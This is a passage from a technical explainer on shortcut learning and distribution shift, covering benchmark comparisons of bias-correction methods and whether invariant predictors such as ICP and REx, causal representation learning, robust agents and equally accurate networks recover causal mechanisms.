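| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
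| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

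CFKD was best in six of the nine cases, but it alone had the help of a teacher, a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%.

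Last-layer retraining did much worse than in the experiments on Waterbirds, partly because of the study's design. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, although the method's inventors recommend held-out ones. There were usually 32 such images, and the network often already classified all of them correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 93 images per group, last-layer retraining came second. The networks also started from random weights, so they lacked the pretrained features that help so much on Waterbirds. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it had to repair a biased network instead of training a new one.

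A team may have no group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which produces a heatmap of the pixels behind each prediction and groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy worked well only on Squares, and they could not get usable labels in four of the nine cases. In the Blond data, it grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. On the symmetric Smiling data, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there, and RR-ClArC's average fell from 68.7% to 57.0%.

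Choosing settings was also unreliable, because accuracy in a rare group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This may explain why RR-ClArC improved from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric Squares data when it used SpRAy's slightly less accurate labels. Delzer and Bender trained only one biased network per dataset version, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Where specialised methods help

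The type of shift helps explain the mixed results. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which a new domain contains new kinds of input, from correlation shift, in which the link between a feature and the label changes. Sketches are a diversity shift for a network trained on photographs, while reversed colours in Colored MNIST are a correlation shift.

Diversity shift is the main kind of shift in DomainBed's five datasets of ordinary pictures, and specialised objectives help little there. With training-domain validation, standard training (ERM) averaged 63.8% accuracy on these datasets, CORAL 64.1% and IRM 62.5%. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms learn features that look alike across the training domains but not in unseen ones, which may be one reason the objectives help so little. Other algorithms made the features more alike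 across all domains, but also less informative in the new domain.

Under correlation shift, the benefit depends on how strong the shortcut is and what the team knows about it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and found significant gains over ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it entirely and did worse than chance when the correlation reversed. Even then, the specialised methods performed far worse than a model trained without the shortcut. These methods had to infer from the domains what was unstable. Methods that use labels for the shortcut have produced much larger gains, as in Müller and Berens' X-ray tests.

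Few tests combine a shift in spurious correlations with a shift to an unseen domain. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but no unseen domain, while most of DomainBed has unseen domains but no deliberate spurious correlations. Delzer and Bender's study also lacks an unseen domain, since even its Camelyon17 test images come from the two hospitals in the training data. A new hospital will often bring both shifts, with an unfamiliar scanner and a different mix of patients, so good results on either kind of benchmark are weak evidence of how a method would perform there.

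## Does a predictor that ignores shortcuts recover the causal mechanism?

A network can stay accurate in a new hospital without modelling how disease alters an X-ray. Yet papers on invariance and shortcut removal often describe their results in causal terms. "Recovering the mechanism" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others.

### Four meanings of recovery

Recovering the causal mechanism can mean four things, each more demanding than the last. The first is finding the right features, which are X* for the birds and the direct causes of Y in a table of measured variables. The second is finding the conditional distribution P(Y | direct causes), which gives the frequency of each value of Y when someone intervenes to set the causes. The third is finding the structural function f in Y := f(direct causes, U), where U is the noise. The fourth is finding the whole causal model,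 including its graph and the mechanism for every variable.

The difference between the conditional distribution and the structural function matters for questions about single cases. Suppose readers' votes on a review match the quality of its writing 80% of the time. All readers might judge by quality, with a random 20% of votes flipped by mistake. Or 60% of readers might judge by quality, while 20% always vote "helpful" and 20% never do. Under either structural function, a well-written review has an 80% chance of a helpful vote and a badly written one has a 20% chance.

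If a well-written review received a helpful vote, would the same reader have found it helpful had it been badly written? Under the first function, the reader certainly would not have. Under the second, there is a 25% probability (0.2/0.8) that they would, because a quarter of such votes come from readers who always vote "helpful". Peters and colleagues point out that we usually cannot answer such questions from data, because we observe each case under only one set of conditions.

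| Method | What it aims to recover |
|---|---|
| Group balancing, group DRO, last-layer retraining | None of the four; the aim is accuracy on the worst group |
| Shortcut removal | The right features, by way of the best predictor that uses only them |
| Invariant causal prediction (ICP) | The direct causes of Y and, in linear models, their coefficients |
| IRM and REx | A stable relation between features and Y, which is P(Y \| direct causes) under further assumptions |
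| Causal representation learning | The hidden variables behind the raw data and, ideally, the whole causal model |

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduces REx, states that its goal is generalisation rather than causal inference. It adds that prediction can sometimes use non-causal relationships, but that choosing an intervention requires a truly causal model.

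### Two causal models with the same predictor

For the birds, the best risk-invariant predictor applies Bayes' rule to the mechanism P(X* | Y):

P(Y=1 | X*) = P(X* | Y=1) · P(Y=1) / [P(X* | Y=1) · P(Y=1) + P(X* | Y=0) · P(Y=0)]

The predictor therefore infers species from appearance, the reverse of the causal direction, and its output also depends on how common waterbirds are. Makar and colleagues prove that this predictor is optimal for a family of distributions in which P(Y) stays fixed.

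Suppose X* and Y are single bits. Both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in another 40%, and each of the two possible mismatches occurs in 10%. These data fit two models equally well. In the first, Y causes X*, as species causes shape. In the second, X* causes Y, as when a person assigns the label by looking at the shape and sometimes makes mistakes. In both models, the best prediction when X* = 1 is that Y = 1 with probability 0.8, but intervening on X* changes the distribution of Y only in the second.

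| Quantity | Y causes X* | X* causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1) when we observe X* = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1) after we set X* to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| P(X*=1) after we set Y to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1) when we observe X* = 1, after the cause becomes 1 in 90% of cases | 0.97 | 0.8 |

In the last row, Y causes X* and P(Y=1) rises to 0.9. The prior odds are 9 to 1 and the shape multiplies them by 4, so the right prediction is 36/37, or about 0.97. A bird with the other shape is still a waterbird with probability 0.69, so the best policy is to answer "waterbird" every time, which is right in 90% of cases, compared with 80% for the old predictor.

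If X* causes Y instead, making X* = 1 more common leaves the prediction at 0.8. It also cannot raise P(Y=1) to 0.9, because Y equals 1 in at most 80% of cases however common X* = 1 becomes. P(Y=1) could reach 0.9 only if the mechanism for Y changed.

More training data from the same distribution would not help to choose between the models, and neither would inspecting the predictor, since it is the same function in both. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the labels arose, an intervention, or further assumptions about the form of the mechanisms.

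Even someone who knows that species causes shape cannot always recover the mechanism from the predictor. Suppose some birds hide their shape by tucking in their heads, equally often in both species. The predictor outputs 0.8 or 0.2 for birds with a visible shape and 0.5 for the others. These outputs are the same whether 1% or 60% of birds hide their shape, although a model of how birds look would have to include that percentage.

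### What invariant causal prediction identifies

Invariance can recover more of the causal mechanism when the inputs include causes of the label, as they often do in tables of measured variables. ICP selects direct causes of Y and, in a linear model, gives confidence intervals for their coefficients. If each test and each interval has an error rate of at most α, the intervals cover all the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

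Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varied more in the experiments than in ordinary observations. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first's activity, although a single pair of variables does not rule out other explanations.

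Identifying all the causes can take fewer interventions than there are variables. Peters and colleagues prove that a single intervention on one direct cause is enough in some linear models, even if the researcher does not know which variable it changed. All the other direct causes must directly affect the changed cause, which must not affect any of them, and the coefficients must not be finely tuned.

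ICP can miss every cause of an outcome if the parameters of the causal system are finely tuned. Suppose Y = A + B + noise, where B = −A + noise. The direct effect of A on Y cancels its effect through B, so setting A to zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. Setting B to zero also leaves it unchanged if A varies as much as the noise in B. The empty set of variables then passes ICP's test, and ICP returns no causes, although A and B both cause Y.

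ICP can recover the causal features and, in linear models, the conditional distribution. It also gives the structural function, but only because the model assumes additive noise. It does not recover the rest of the graph. Even a perfect version of ICP would not help with the bird photographs, because nothing in a photograph causes the bird's species. If waterbirds are equally common in every domain, the empty set passes the invariance test, and ICP correctly returns no features.

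### When equal risks lead to the mechanism

REx requires only that risks be equal across domains, which is a weaker requirement than ICP's. The REx paper proves that equal risks can be enough to recover P(Y | direct causes). The proof assumes that the inputs include all the direct causes of Y and that the domains differ only by interventions on the inputs. It also assumes that Y is equally hard to predict at every input, even for someone who knows the mechanism. Otherwise, an intervention could make harder inputs more common in some domains, and the true mechanism would have unequal risks across domains.

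One theorem covers linear models. If the domains include three different fixed values for each input variable, a predictor with the same squared error in all of them must have the causal coefficients. A small example shows why two values are not enough. Let Y = 2X plus noise of variance 1, and let the model predict bX. When an intervention sets X to x, the expected squared error is

(2 − b)² · x² + 1

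This is the same at x = 1 and x = −1 for every b, so even a model that ignores X passes. Adding a domain with x = 2 leaves b = 2 as the only solution. In general, the condition is a quadratic equation in x, so a wrong coefficient can satisfy it for at most two values of x.

The other theorem covers any predictor, but it requires equal risks under every intervention on the inputs. Among the predictors that meet this requirement, the one with the lowest risk outputs exactly P(Y | direct causes). Suppose a rival predictor gives a different output at some input x. In the domain where an intervention holds the input at x, the rival has a higher risk than the mechanism. Since each predictor's risk is the same in every domain, the rival's risk is higher everywhere. The REx paper offers this result only as insight into the principle, since no one has data from infinitely many domains.

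With fewer domains, the result depends on what changes between them. Take the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ again, with coefficients of 1, and predict Y by aX₁ + bX₂. The risk is

(a + b − 1)² · σ₁² + (b − 1)² · σ_Y² + b² · σ₂²

where σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise in X₁, Y and X₂. If one variance changes between domains, equal risks require its multiplier to be zero. The table gives the best predictor that meets this condition when the other two variances are 1.

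| What changes between domains | Weight on the cause X₁ | Weight on the effect X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Noise in Y | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of X₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

REx recovers the mechanism for Y only in the first row. The second row violates the assumption that no intervention acts on Y, and REx returns the anti-causal predictor, as the paper acknowledges. The third row satisfies that assumption but lacks interventions on X₂. All three predictors have equal risks across their training domains, so equal risks alone do not show whether REx has found the mechanism.

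Editing a photograph does not change the species of the bird that was photographed. In the bird graph, the general theorem therefore implies that the only predictor with the lowest equal risk under arbitrary interventions on the image is the base rate of waterbirds, which ignores the image. This constant is the correct mechanism for Y because Y has no causes among the inputs, so in anti-causal tasks a useful classifier is different from the mechanism for the label.

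### Removing features until only the causal ones are left

Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, propose reaching a causal model by elimination. They compare this to the scientific method, in which researchers reject hypotheses that contradict the data and provisionally keep the rest. In their account, a learner has to extract variables from raw data, identify which ones matter for the target, and learn exactly how those relate to it. Removing spurious features deals with the second task.

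The learner receives examples in order and updates its weights after each one. If a feature's link with the label changes over time, its weight keeps moving. The learner therefore tracks the variance of every weight and suppresses features whose weights vary more than average. Nobody has to mark where one domain ends and the next begins.

They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which the agreement between colour and label occasionally switches between 80% and 90%. The inputs were the digit's identity and its colour. When they reversed the colours, ordinary online learning was right in 10% of cases and their method in 75%, the best possible. Shuffling the examples made the weight variances useless for detecting colour, because the evidence was in the order of the examples.

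A version that learned features from images reached 68.7%. To save time, however, the researchers measured instability on batches sorted by the hidden colour rate. When they fixed that rate at 85%, the same method kept colour as a feature, and its accuracy with reversed colours fell to 14.0%. Elimination therefore removes features whose link with the label has been seen to change. The remaining features may not be causal, so Javed and colleagues avoid calling them that.

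Colored MNIST is also a favourable case because its labels come from the digits, apart from the added noise. Predicting the label from shape with 75% confidence is therefore both the stable prediction and the mechanism for the label. In the bird photographs, the stable prediction differs from the mechanism. Javed and colleagues define the true causal model of a target as one that predicts it correctly over the complete data distribution. By that definition, a predictor could qualify in both of the two-bit models above, even though the two models imply different results for every intervention.

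### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning, the programme that Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021, aims to go beyond prediction and recover the hidden variables behind images or other raw data, along with the causal relations between them. The main theoretical question is identifiability, or whether the data determine these variables and relations.

A predictor that ignores shortcuts often does not recover the causal mechanism when it is trained on only one domain. Suppose two hidden factors, shape and lighting, are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the observed features are a linear mixture of them. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two new factors that are also independent and normal with variance 1. A representation that blends shape with lighting therefore fits the data as well as one that separates them.

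A second domain can resolve this. Let the variance of lighting rise to 4 while shape stays the same. A combination c·shape + d·lighting then has its variance multiplied by

(c² + 4d²) / (c² + d²)

This ratio is 1 only if the combination contains no lighting, and 4 only if it contains no shape. The learner can therefore find both factors, but not their scale or sign. Wang and colleagues' subspace recovery uses the same kind of invariance to separate stable features from spurious ones.

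The example assumes linear mixing and independent factors. When hidden factors affect one another, identifiability theorems typically require interventions on each of them, and nonlinear mixtures need still stronger assumptions. A photograph collection with two or three domains and no record of what changed between them is far from meeting these conditions. Even a successful method would find only the right features, and sometimes the graph that connects them. Determining whether shape causes the label or the label causes shape would need separate evidence.

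### Agents that adapt to every intervention

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent acts nearly optimally under every intervention in a large enough set, anyone who knows how it would act under those interventions can reconstruct a causal model of its environment. This seems to imply that robustness alone is enough to recover the causal mechanism.

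The agent makes a decision that earns a utility, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of its own policy. The interventions can change any variable in the environment by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a value or reversing it. They also include mixtures, where each intervention happens with a given probability.

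If the agent has zero regret under all of them, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that affects the utility. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model. The error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may omit weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. In the two-bit example, for instance, an agent must guess Y without seeing X*, but it knows which intervention is in force. The intervention sets X* to 1 with probability p and otherwise sets Y to 0.

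- If X* causes Y, then P(Y=1) = 0.8p, and the best guess changes from 0 to 1 at p = 0.625.
- If Y causes X*, setting X* has no effect on Y, so P(Y=1) = 0.5p, and guessing 1 is never better than guessing 0.

An observer can therefore learn the direction of the arrow from the agent's guesses alone. The switching point also gives the strength of the effect, since 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An agent with regret as high as 0.1 might switch anywhere between p = 0.56 and p = 0.69. The observer would then estimate the effect at between 0.73 and 0.89, which still rules out 0.5.

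The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds for classification but not for driving a car.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so adapting is not trivial.
- The set of variables open to intervention includes all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The observer knows the utility function and the agent's policy under every mixture of interventions.

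A few finely tuned environments are exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. Richens and Everitt tell the agent which shift occurred, because that makes its task easier. Their result also covers an agent that performs as well without being told.

A classifier that ignores shortcuts is not such an agent, because its regret is too high. In the model where Y causes X*, if an intervention turns every bird into a waterbird, the fixed predictor is right in 80% of cases, while the best policy is always right. If an intervention instead reverses the shape, the fixed predictor is right in 20% of cases and the best policy in 80%. Makar and colleagues guarantee constant risk when the link between background and label changes, rather than near-optimal decisions under every intervention. A test on a few new hospitals covers even fewer shifts.

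Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. They also think the theorem supports causal representation learning, since strong robustness requires a causal model. This support applies only when strong robustness is needed, and a team that only needs protection against a changing background does not need it.

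Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents whose actions change their environment. The agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.60 when n is 2 and 0.06 when n is 101. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its behaviour may give no information about these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. A classifier that labels one image at a time is more like this agent than like one that plans a hundred steps ahead, although its labels, unlike an agent's actions, do not change the environment it is tested on.

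### Do equally accurate networks work in the same way?

Research on the internal workings of networks uses "mechanism" differently, to mean how a network computes its output. Networks with similar accuracy can differ in this sense too, which is further evidence that accuracy does not determine what a network has learned.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two networks mechanistically similar if their losses are unaffected by the same changes to the inputs, such as a new background. They trained image networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In some training sets, each picture contained a small box whose position indicated the label. Networks trained with the box became much less accurate when its position was random, while networks trained without it were unaffected.

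The researchers then looked for paths between two such networks along which the weights change gradually from one set to the other without raising the loss. They found curved paths but no straight ones, even after reordering the units to make the networks as alike as possible. They concluded that if no straight path exists between two networks even after such reordering, the networks respond to different features.

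This matters for repairing a network because ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves it connected to its starting point by a straight path. Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean data may leave the shortcut in use. Their warning depends on experiments as well as analysis, because a straight path does not prove that nothing has changed. They also developed a fine-tuning method that moves the network away from such paths. On synthetic datasets, it reduced reliance on shortcuts more than several recent alternatives did.

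Two networks can respond to the same features and still compute the answer differently. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate. To find the units responsible, they replaced the activity of a few units with their activity on a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time varied in size across networks.

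Similar differences appear in language models. Two models whose training differed only in the random seed reached 99% and 97% accuracy on the same task. One model carried the answer in a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, and the other needed five.

Such counts can exaggerate a difference because they jump when a set of units crosses the 90% threshold. In one recurrent network, the count fell from four to three between two stages of training, while accuracy hardly changed. He and colleagues also give a cleaner example, a pair of networks with exactly the same relation between input and output after a fixed delay. Testing that relation can never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

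A single network may not have a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit can have several interpretations. Researchers could also match several algorithms to the same network.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It looks for small subspaces of a network's activity that are both necessary and sufficient for a task, and it found that six language models share a one-dimensional subspace for matching verbs to their subjects. This may be compatible with the results of He and colleagues, since the same direction of activity could come from one attention head or from five. If so, whether two networks work in the same way depends on the level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*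 (2026) offers an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first finding it, which could make such comparisons more systematic.

None of these experiments tests whether a network's computation resembles the process that produced its data. A 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Richens and Everitt discuss, comes closer. A language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. Training on prediction alone, with no penalty for using shortcuts, can therefore lead a network to model the process behind its data. But the legality of a move depends on the whole board, so modelling the board improves prediction. Telling waterbirds from landbirds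 requires only a few reliable features of the bird, so learning how a species comes to look the way it does would help a network much less.
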